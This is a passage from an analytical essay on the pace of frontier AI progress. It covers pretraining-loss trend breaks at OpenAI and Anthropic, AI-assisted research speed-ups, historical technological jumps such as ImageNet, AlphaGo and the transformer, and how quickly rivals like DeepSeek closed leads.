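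The change in OpenAI's loss is a trend break, at least so far, because the loss kept falling from model to model. A single jump would have produced one unusually good model, followed by a return to the old slope. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3 and describes a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap to an internal model that METR left out of its fit. Nine months at the new rate equal 5.3 years of progress at the old one, so by AI Impacts' measure OpenAI was about 4.6 years ahead of its earlier trend by November 2026. That is less than half of what AI Impacts calls a substantial jump, but the figure grows by about six months for every month the new rate lasts.

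The old rate was unusually slow, however. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out at most a year apart, so OpenAI was then improving at more than half the recent pace. Improvement then nearly stopped. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.2's pretraining was barely better than that of GPT-4, a model nearly three years older, and GPT-5.5 only matched the larger GPT-4.5 of early 2025. From GPT-4 to the first model at 0.76, the loss fell by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year, slower than in 2022. Much of the break could therefore be a recovery from a long pause.

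### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

One possible cause is that AI systems had begun to speed up OpenAI's own research, but the timing fits poorly. A better pretraining method affects the loss curve only after testing and months of training, so the discoveries behind a break in February 2026 mostly date from 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. Pachocki also expects AI's main contribution to come later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) forecasts a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. AI assistance could still explain why the loss kept falling quickly through the rest of 2026.

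The main rival explanation does not depend on help from AI. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. In this account, fixing its pretraining problems also let OpenAI use computation that it had been unable to exploit, in a series of progressively larger runs. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates, so there was enough time for such a series if some runs overlapped. gw does not claim to have proved this, but regards it as the default explanation.

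Rough arithmetic suggests that the delayed research would not have been enough without the extra computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 3.5 times as efficient every two years. Two years of delayed research would then be equivalent to a 3.5-fold increase in computation.

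The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 seems to require more. With the scaling exponent of 0.083 measured on Pythia, it would take about nine times as many parameters even if a perfect model's loss were zero, and about 240 times as many if no model could get below 0.5. OpenAI's private research may have been better than the public methods, and the exponent for its code may differ from the one for Pythia's text, but both parts of gw's explanation are probably necessary. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation, which would largely settle the matter.

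Part of the break could also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the record may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it can cover the same code with fewer tokens, and each token is then harder to predict. If it uses 5% fewer, the average loss per token of a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before would rise from 0.91 to 0.91/0.95, or about 0.96. That rise equals more than two years of progress at the old rate, and it would make progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was. It would exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it couldn't produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

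The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different worry, that a test on code may overstate newer models' general improvement because they train on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this on 19 models whose parameters anyone can download. Their losses on code, web text and miscellaneous text correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to the results. OpenAI's models might behave differently, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. Still, nobody has identified an artefact that could explain a fall this large.

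The explanations have different consequences for competitors. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its rapid progress should slow once the backlog is cleared, and a rival that never paused would have little to catch up on. If AI-assisted research caused the break, the faster rate could last or increase, and a rival with weaker research tools would fall further behind every month.

### Anthropic's curve

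Anthropic provides a partial test because its pretraining did not pause. Its chief science officer published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR concludes that Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of the difference to the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was relatively flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

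This fits the backlog explanation well, since a company without a backlog should show a weaker break. But a backlog doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss sped up at all. The two companies used different text, so the curves can't show which is ahead in pretraining.

Kaplan's larger objection is that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable, because it measures the network after pretraining but before RL. Large-scale RL has produced big gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and other measures while barely changing the loss. For example, Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and attributes much of the gain to RL.

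Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models gain 6 points a year, and at that rate that 22-point gap would have taken about 3.7 years. OpenAI released the two models eleven months apart, so o3 was about 2.7 years ahead of that trend. Someone who followed only OpenAI's pretraining would have seen almost no change. A company may also be able to do the reverse, improving its pretraining greatly before it turns the improvement into useful abilities.

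Ivanov estimated how much models improve without a lower pretraining loss. Across the 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, a simple formula based on a model's pretraining loss and release date predicted its ECI score well. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (35–75%, allowing for statistical error) did not require a lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the same share applies to OpenAI or Anthropic.

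### The speed-up of 2024 and its spread

The clearest break in capability indices came in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of its four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On the three measures that accelerated, the best fit was two straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply, so their arrival was both a jump and a trend break.

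Epoch AI cannot say which part of the new approach was responsible, because within a few months developers began training with much more RL, letting models write out their reasoning, and using more computation for each answer. The three measures of progress also focus on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and RL works best, so progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

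The industry-wide trend also combines companies whose progress sped up at different times. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the ECI record by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that continued into late 2026. The 2024 break was in the trend for OpenAI's models, which then held the record for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope roughly doubled, about as much as OpenAI's had, and then stayed constant.

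If each company sped up once, the two speedups do not compound into a fourfold increase in the frontier's rate of progress. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either speedup, so after its own it was again the faster of the two, and it caught up and took the lead. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale RL for reasoning caused both speedups and that Anthropic started using it later. Anthropic had sold reasoning models since early 2025, so on this view it was late to scale up the training, not to adopt the basic idea.

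If nostalgebraist is right, one developer invented a technique that doubled its rate of progress, but a competitor obtained the same doubling about a year later and then overtook it. This counts against a decisive lead, because such a technique is close to the ideal case for a runaway leader.

### Anthropic's speed-up since October 2025

METR has studied the later break in more detail and favours a different cause. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, training computation, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training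 computation does not explain this. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The estimate of a doubling ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as about 1.3 to 3 times. The main measure is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI (AECI).

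For AI to be the main cause, it would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's ability depends on the amount of training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must improve two to three times as fast for ability to improve twice as fast. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

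research output ∝ √(labour × computation for experiments)

With a fixed amount of computation for experiments, doubling the output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about twelve times. The two figures are surprisingly close, but the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

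Outsiders cannot check the stronger evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and that one Anthropic researcher quoted there preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, which Anthropic also redacted.

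METR's account and nostalgebraist's could both be partly right. Large-scale RL may have started the acceleration in late 2025, and AI assistance may have sustained it. The redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks describing some of the causes would help its rivals copy them.

In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computation and organisational investment. In late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. These statements are hard to reconcile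 unless the change was very recent or too small to show up in the index. If the October finding was right, having AI write most of the code is not enough to double a developer's rate of progress.

### Whether Claude Mythos was a jump

Some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration may come from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026 and belonged to a new model family above Anthropic's Opus models. dprkay found it so much better than Opus 4.7 that it was hard not to see a jump. METR rejects the idea that a jump explains all of the acceleration, so dprkay refitted METR's graph with both a jump and a change of slope, which matched the data quite well. In this fit, progress after the jump was 1.63 times as fast as before it, instead of twice as fast.

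The two accounts are hard to tell apart with only a year of data. Suppose a developer had been gaining 14 points a year. It would gain 28 points in the next year if its rate doubled, and 27.8 if it made a one-time jump of 5 points and then progressed 1.63 times as fast as before. After two years the totals would be 56 and 50.6, and only then would the difference start to be distinguishable from noise. The error bars on Anthropic's index are large, and dprkay acknowledges that a single straight line might also be correct.

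Later models suggest that Anthropic's other models soon began to share Mythos's advantage. dprkay's trend line for these smaller models rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27–29 for the Mythos line, so they were catching up. dprkay suggests that Anthropic was training them on Mythos's output. Opus 5.5 ended up close to the Mythos trend. This shows what is technically possible for a follower, but an outside rival might not be able to do the same, because it would lack Anthropic's unrestricted access to its own best model.

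dprkay also identifies a reason to distrust smooth trends in any capability index. Benchmark designers respond to the latest models, and developers respond to the latest benchmarks. This could pull scores towards a straight line even when the underlying ability jumps.

### Why the measures disagree

OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster in February 2026. METR expected some change in both the ECI and its own capability index, the MCI, because a lower loss should make models more capable, but neither index shows a break at that time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's survey of public models, uses the MCI and also states that abilities are getting harder to measure.

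The mismatch is large if pretraining accounts for about half of all progress, as in Ivanov's downloadable models. If that half sped up sevenfold while the rest stayed the same, the overall rate would rise from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 7 = 4. A fourfold acceleration would be obvious on any index. If pretraining had accounted for only a tenth of OpenAI's progress before the break, the overall rate would rise to 0.9 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6, which a few noisy data points could hide. Pretraining's share was probably small, because OpenAI's loss was flat before 2026.

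METR proposed a further explanation in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many output tokens, for instance by reasoning at length. Benchmarks such as those in the ECI and MCI let models write as much as is useful, so scores can rise through better use of output tokens even when the loss barely moves. The gains in OpenAI's models would have come mainly from longer and better reasoning in 2024 and 2025, and more of them came from pretraining in 2026. If one source of progress slowed as the other sped up, the total could rise smoothly.

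METR presents this as a possible explanation, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. The explanation is plausible, and it illustrates how a large break in one component can leave overall ability close to its old trend. The overall trend matters more to a rival. OpenAI's pretraining improved faster than at any time since at least 2023, but Anthropic had the highest ECI score in November 2026.

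### A threshold between successive models

A smooth index can still miss a sharp change in what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks to test whether models can break into them without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these tests, on a small and weakly defended network. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for its hardest network so far. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

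The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. The comparison between models is still striking, because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and a model with a true success rate below about 78% would do that less than 5% of the time.

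All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the difference, as it does in arithmetic, but a small improvement would still not produce it. Suppose that a break-in requires a long series of steps, that any error ends the attempt, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's true success rate was 5%. To reach 78%, its successor would have to make about one-twelfth as many errors per step, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.78 is about 12. Alternatively, GPT-5.6 Sol may have lacked one skill essential to the task, or the newer models may have been much better at recovering from mistakes.

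OpenAI's models went from no successes to near-certain success between one generation and the next. It is unclear whether other companies' models did the same, because the AI Security Institute had not yet tested their latest models on the same network.

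## Past techniques that opened new problems

A few years of model releases is a short record for judging how often progress jumps. Other technologies have records going back decades or centuries, and AI has had at least three techniques that changed which problems programs could solve: deep learning for images, learned evaluation in Go, and the transformer for language.

### Jumps in other technologies

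AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. It found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of the trends, and at least one of a hundred years or more in 15. Many of the records are so sparse or erratic that a point far above the best-guess line is not very surprising. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a hundred years that also clearly departed from an established trend.

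*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten cases: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and the superconductor YBCO.

Some of these jumps came from steady progress that had to cross a threshold before it counted. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. With enough range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speed. But no aeroplane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed without stopping until 1919, and by then aeroplanes were about four times as fast as liners. The record therefore took in sixteen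 years of improvement in one day, and jumped by the equivalent of about 350 years of progress at the previous rate. Grace points out that anyone comparing the speeds of rockets and aeroplanes could have foreseen the similar jump that missiles made in 1957.

Other jumps came from new physics. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half as strong as TNT to twice as strong, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A few records jumped because nobody had seen much point in raising them before. The Great Eastern, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years.

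Large jumps were much rarer in measures that came closer to a product's main purpose. The six measures of this kind, such as the cotton one worker could clean in a day, averaged 0.3 jumps of ten years or more, and none of them jumped by a century. The 16 measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more. Even nuclear weapons brought no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. An AI benchmark for one skill is more like a measure of a single feature, while the overall ability that matters in a race is closer to a measure of purpose, so large jumps in overall ability should be rarer.

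Jumps also tended to accompany sharp changes in the rate of progress. Such changes occurred in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a rival who sees a jump should prepare for further rapid progress.

### How AI Impacts chose its cases

AI Impacts was looking for jumps, so it found more of them than a random sample would contain. It collected about ninety suggestions from acquaintances, social media, a bounty, and an image search for abrupt graphs, then favoured those that seemed likely to contain a jump and had easily found data. Around fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished. Of the trends it investigated, 32% contained a clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts treats this figure as a loose upper limit on how often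 such jumps occur in similar technologies.

AI Impacts may also have missed real jumps, because it studied some trends over short periods and poor data can hide a jump. For example, the price of books fell steeply after the invention of the printing press, but the earlier price data were too uncertain to show a clear departure from the trend.

On average, each trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a clear jump of more than a century's progress. If AI measures behaved the same way, someone who followed one measure over ten years would have about a 1% chance of seeing such a jump, while someone who followed a hundred over the same period would expect to see one. A single spectacular result is therefore weak evidence that AI as a whole is prone to jumps, especially if people noticed that measure because it had jumped.

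### Computer chess

Neither of the two AI trends in the survey contained a jump of ten years. One was the rating of the best program on a Swedish list, whose operators rate chess programs by playing them against each other. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win.

In its discussion of AGI, AI Impacts describes a jump in this record in 2007, worth a little over five years of earlier progress. Its later *Historic trends in chess AI* puts the jump at four years and dates it to 2008. It also notes that the operators began testing some programs on a much faster computer just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place, so the ratings combined the gains from the new program and the faster hardware.

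A second rating list, which did not change its hardware at that time, helps to separate the two. According to rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*, the best program on this list gained 87 points in 2008, compared with an average of 39 a year from 2006 to 2021. The jump was therefore

87/39 − 1 ≈ 1.2 years

Better software put Rybka's developer about a year ahead of the trend, and much of the remaining jump on the Swedish list probably came from the new computer.

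### Image recognition

In the annual ImageNet contest, programs had to identify which of 1,000 categories the main object in a photograph belonged to. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and it made an error if none matched the label. According to the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the early winners used visual features that researchers had designed by hand, such as patterns of edges, and a fairly simple statistical classifier that learned which features went with which objects.

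No team got its error below 25% in 2010 or 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto reached 16.4% with a neural network now known as AlexNet, while the runner-up had 26.2%. AlexNet learned its features directly from the pixels. It was a convolutional network, meaning that it applied the same small filters across the whole image and could recognise a pattern wherever it appeared.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump against the only earlier progress on record, from 28.2% to 25.8%:

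(25.8 − 16.4)/(28.2 − 25.8) − 1 ≈ 2.9 years

The answer rises to about four years if the logarithm of the error improves steadily, and to about six if the reciprocal of the error does. Two earlier contests are too few to show which is right.

The following years are more informative. The figures up to 2014 come from the organisers, and the last comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

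| Year | Winning error | Reduction from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |

AlexNet's improvement looks extraordinary compared with 2011, but the next three years brought similar gains, so deep learning mainly caused a trend break. On the logarithmic scale, the 2015 winner was about 18 years ahead of the old trend, more than four times as far as AlexNet had been. It was also the first winner to beat a trained human, whose error rate is about 5%.

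Teams outside Toronto also made some of these later gains. Most entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and nine teams beat AlexNet's score that year.

AlexNet also depended on things its creators did not invent. Convolutional networks dated from the 1980s, the contest supplied about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and graphics chips made it practical to train 60 million parameters. Dropout, a newer technique, randomly switches off units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them.

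The combination had already succeeded on a smaller problem, so an attentive rival could have had a year's warning. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) describes how his team won a 2011 traffic-sign recognition contest with convolutional networks trained on graphics chips. The networks made half as many errors as humans and a sixth as many as the best method without neural networks. This fits a pattern described in Korzekwa's *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), in which lesser-known advances precede many famous ones.

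### Go

A program can play chess well by searching many moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with rules that experts wrote. This method worked poorly for Go, because Go has far more possible moves and nobody had managed to write good scoring rules for it. From about 2006, the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a move by playing out many semi-random games after it. They reached the level of strong amateurs but could beat professionals only with a handicap.

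DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to this search. The first picked out promising moves, so the program could ignore most others. The second estimated who was winning, so the program did not have to rely on random games alone. DeepMind trained the first network on about 30 million positions from human games, improved it through play against versions of itself, and used the resulting games to train the second. AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

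In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go without training on human games, starting from random play. Searching with a network finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search and predict the winner. The improved network then made the next search stronger. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Later that year, AlphaZero used nearly the same method to surpass the best existing programs in chess and shogi as well.

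The size of the jump is uncertain. DeepMind wrote in 2016 that experts had expected a victory over a professional to be at least a decade away, but that expectation doesn't show how far the result departed from the trend in earlier Go programs. A fair comparison must also account for hardware, because the version that beat the European champion ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts singled out Go ratings adjusted for hardware as a particularly important case to check, but its survey of 38 trends did not include them.

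Some people regard AlphaZero as a jump of another kind, in the number of games one system could master. AI Impacts replies that this matters only if researchers had previously tried hard to increase that number, and it had not investigated whether they had. It is also unconvinced that one simple algorithm might be enough for most intellectual work, because people have invented many simple things and few of them caused large jumps.

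AlphaZero's method needs a perfect simulator. A computer can play millions of games of Go and determine who won each one, but it cannot run millions of wars or product launches. The method made progress possible on problems with exact rules and a clear winner, but its success did not immediately carry over to problems without them.

### What a smooth trend can hide

The essayist Gwern Branwen objects to judging such techniques by their distance from a trend line. In a 2021 debate about the language model GPT-3, Gwern argued that long-run progress is a stack of S-shaped curves. Each method improves quickly and then levels off, and progress continues only if someone finds the next one. On a graph of the best result each year, these curves may look like one smooth line, but the line did not cause anyone to find the new methods. Gwern's examples were Go, where progress with Monte Carlo search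 alone had stalled before AlphaGo, and ImageNet, which older statistical classifiers never solved.

The ImageNet results support this. The 2012 runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so the record would not have improved that year without AlexNet. Extending the pre-2012 trend in a straight line gives an error of about 16% for 2015, more than four times the actual figure.

Gwern also argues that a smooth measure may not predict the abilities people care about. On a standard text-prediction test, GPT-3 was only one or two years ahead of the trend. Yet nobody had forecast that a model at that level would learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

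Defenders of trends replied that forecasters also extend trends in performance on specific tasks, which often tracks prediction error closely. In one Google study of chatbots, human ratings rose almost in a straight line as prediction error fell. The defenders added that GPT-3 had confirmed the trend when many critics expected it to break. They also said that anyone who expects jumps should name a measure in advance and bet on it. They found it suspicious that the smooth quantities were always easy to measure while the jumpy ones were hard to measure.

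Both sides leave out how far a developer would fall behind its competitors if it kept using an exhausted method. The trend in the best result is a poor measure of that gap. In 2012 the gap was nearly ten percentage points of error, or about four years of progress at the old rate, and it would have grown every year. It closes only when the follower adopts the new method, so the lead depends on how easily rivals can learn and afford that method.

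### The transformer

Before the transformer, language systems mostly used recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which process a text one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary of what came before. The summary loses details, and the computer cannot start on one token until it has finished the previous one. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, uses attention to access every earlier token directly. It can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which makes much better use of chips that perform thousands of calculations in parallel.

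Recurrent networks could already translate and predict text before the transformer was introduced. The transformer opened a new class of problems only after developers had built far larger versions and trained them on far more text. One of these, GPT-3, appeared in 2020 and could attempt many tasks without separate training for each.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from the published results of about 230 language models, that the transformer improved results as much as using about 7.2 times more training computation would have, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. Better methods of all kinds had been halving the computation needed for a given result every 8.4 months, so this gain equals about two years of progress. The paper also cites a direct comparison in which a transformer matched a 2014 translation network with 61 times less computation.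 At the same rate, that is about four years of progress in three years, so the jump was only about one year by AI Impacts' measure.

### Gains that grow with computation

The transformer's gain over the LSTM seems to depend on the size of the training run, so a single figure for it may be misleading. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and compared how much computation each needed to reach the same loss. At a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. At a lower loss, which takes more computation to reach, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating these results gives a gain of about 77 times at the scale of 2017 training runs, and about 352 times at the scale of 2023 runs even for a transformer of the original type.

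This is a scale-dependent technique, meaning one whose benefit grows with the amount of computation used in training. The effect follows from power laws. Suppose the reducible loss falls with computation C as C^(−a) for the old method and as C^(−b) for the new one, where b is larger than a. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the computation saved gives

gain ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

The gain is the same at every scale if a equals b, but it grows with the size of the training run if b is even slightly larger than a.

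Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. In the example, the design is worth 1.1 times as much computation in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times in a run of 10^25. If the gain follows a power law, those two figures determine the rest:

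| Operations in the training run | Gain (invented example) |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.85 |
| 10^20 | 1.1 |
| 10^22 | 1.8 |
| 10^25 | 4 |

A researcher who tested the design at 10^19 operations would find that it made training less efficient, and might drop it.

Gundlach and colleagues found that few techniques behave this way. Most of the improvements they tested, including better optimisers and activation functions, gave less than a twofold gain that hardly changed with scale. Apart from the transformer, the main exception was a change in how developers divide computation between a larger model and more text. An influential 2020 rule, derived from fairly small runs, put too much computation into model size. This wasted little computation at small scales but more at larger ones, and by 2023 switching to the corrected rule, from 2022, was equivalent to having about 3.7 times as much computation.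 In their reconstruction, the transformer and the corrected rule account for 88% of the improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Their largest figures are uncertain because no network in the scaling experiments had more than 29 million parameters. The estimate for 2023 therefore extrapolates across several orders of magnitude, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change it greatly. Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at only 6.6 times for runs of about the same size, but their main model assumed that both architectures improve with scale at the same rate. The controlled experiments are better evidence that the gain grows with scale, but not that it reached 352 times.

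### What scale does to an immediate jump

If a technique works like this, its inventor gets only part of the benefit at first. The rest comes as training runs grow, which gives rivals time to adopt the technique before the inventor gets the full benefit. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer training ever larger transformers would see its advantage over an LSTM grow by about 63% a year without inventing anything more. A rival that also used transformers would not fall behind if its training runs grew as fast.

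A technique that helps more at larger scales widens the lead of the developer with the most computation, even if a rival discovered it and both use it. In Davidson's example, a developer with 10^25 operations has 1,000 times the computation of one with 10^22. Once both adopt mixture of experts, the larger developer's effective computation grows by a factor of 4 and the smaller one's by 1.8, so the ratio between them rises to about 2,200.

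The delay may be short for today's largest developers, because they can test a new method in runs close to the size of their next model. Davidson gives an example, again with invented numbers, of a company that triples its training computation and improves its methods over a year. The improvements are worth 3.3 times as much computation at the new scale and would already have been worth 2.5 times as much at the old scale, so most of the gain would be available immediately.

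The strongest case for a sudden lead is a technique that looks useless in small experiments. Only a developer willing to spend heavily on an unpromising idea would discover it, and its first large run would show the full benefit. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured, a fourfold gain equals about 17 months of progress in methods. Rivals who tried the idea on a smaller scale would see no reason to copy it until they learned of its benefit from the leader's model or a departing employee.

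## How quickly a lead has been closed

The inventor of a new technique stays ahead until a rival copies it or finds something as good. The catch-up time is how long after one developer reaches a level of ability another does. The best-known recent case is OpenAI's first reasoning model, which a Chinese company matched on several tests about four months later.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and reported that it solved about 45% of the problems in AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, compared with 9% for the earlier GPT-4o. A stronger version, not yet released, solved 74%. OpenAI published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer, but it kept the training method secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

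DeepSeek released a first imitation, R1-Lite-Preview, 69 days after o1-preview came out. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1 as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1's lag at 130 days, which is the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1.

Other starting points give very different answers. OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024, only 46 days before R1. But Reuters had reported in November 2023 on Q*, the OpenAI project that later led to o1. Counting from that report, OpenAI had a head start of about 14 months, though it had a clearly better product on the market for a much shorter time.

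DeepSeek's paper compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December:

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

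The first two rows are effectively ties. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a difference of 0.6 percentage points is less than a fifth of one problem. R1 was well behind o1 on factual knowledge and code editing, and unlike o1, it could not process images. DeepSeek also wrote that R1 was worse than the company's earlier model, V3, at calling software functions and at conversations with many turns. R1 had caught up with o1 on tasks where a computer can check the answers, which is where RL works best, but it was a less complete product than o1. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, notes that R1 did not find use in economically valuable work, unlike the later open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

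Even so, one technique closed most of a large gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, 9.8 months behind the first proprietary model with the same score. R1 came out less than a month later and was 4.3 months behind by Raschka's count. The two figures use different Artificial Analysis indexes, so they are only roughly comparable. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3's pretrained model, so the improvement came from the later stages of training.

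OpenAI had already announced o3 a month before R1 came out, and released it in April 2025. In a table that Epoch AI published in 2026, o3 scores 147.3 on the ECI. xAI's Grok 4 reached 147.4 within 84 days of o3's release. Among open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.2 still scored slightly below o3 in December 2025, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed it in January 2026, nine months after o3's release. Differences of a point are well within the margin of error, but open-weight developers seem to have taken longer to match OpenAI's second generation of reasoning models than its first.

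### The leading models of 2026

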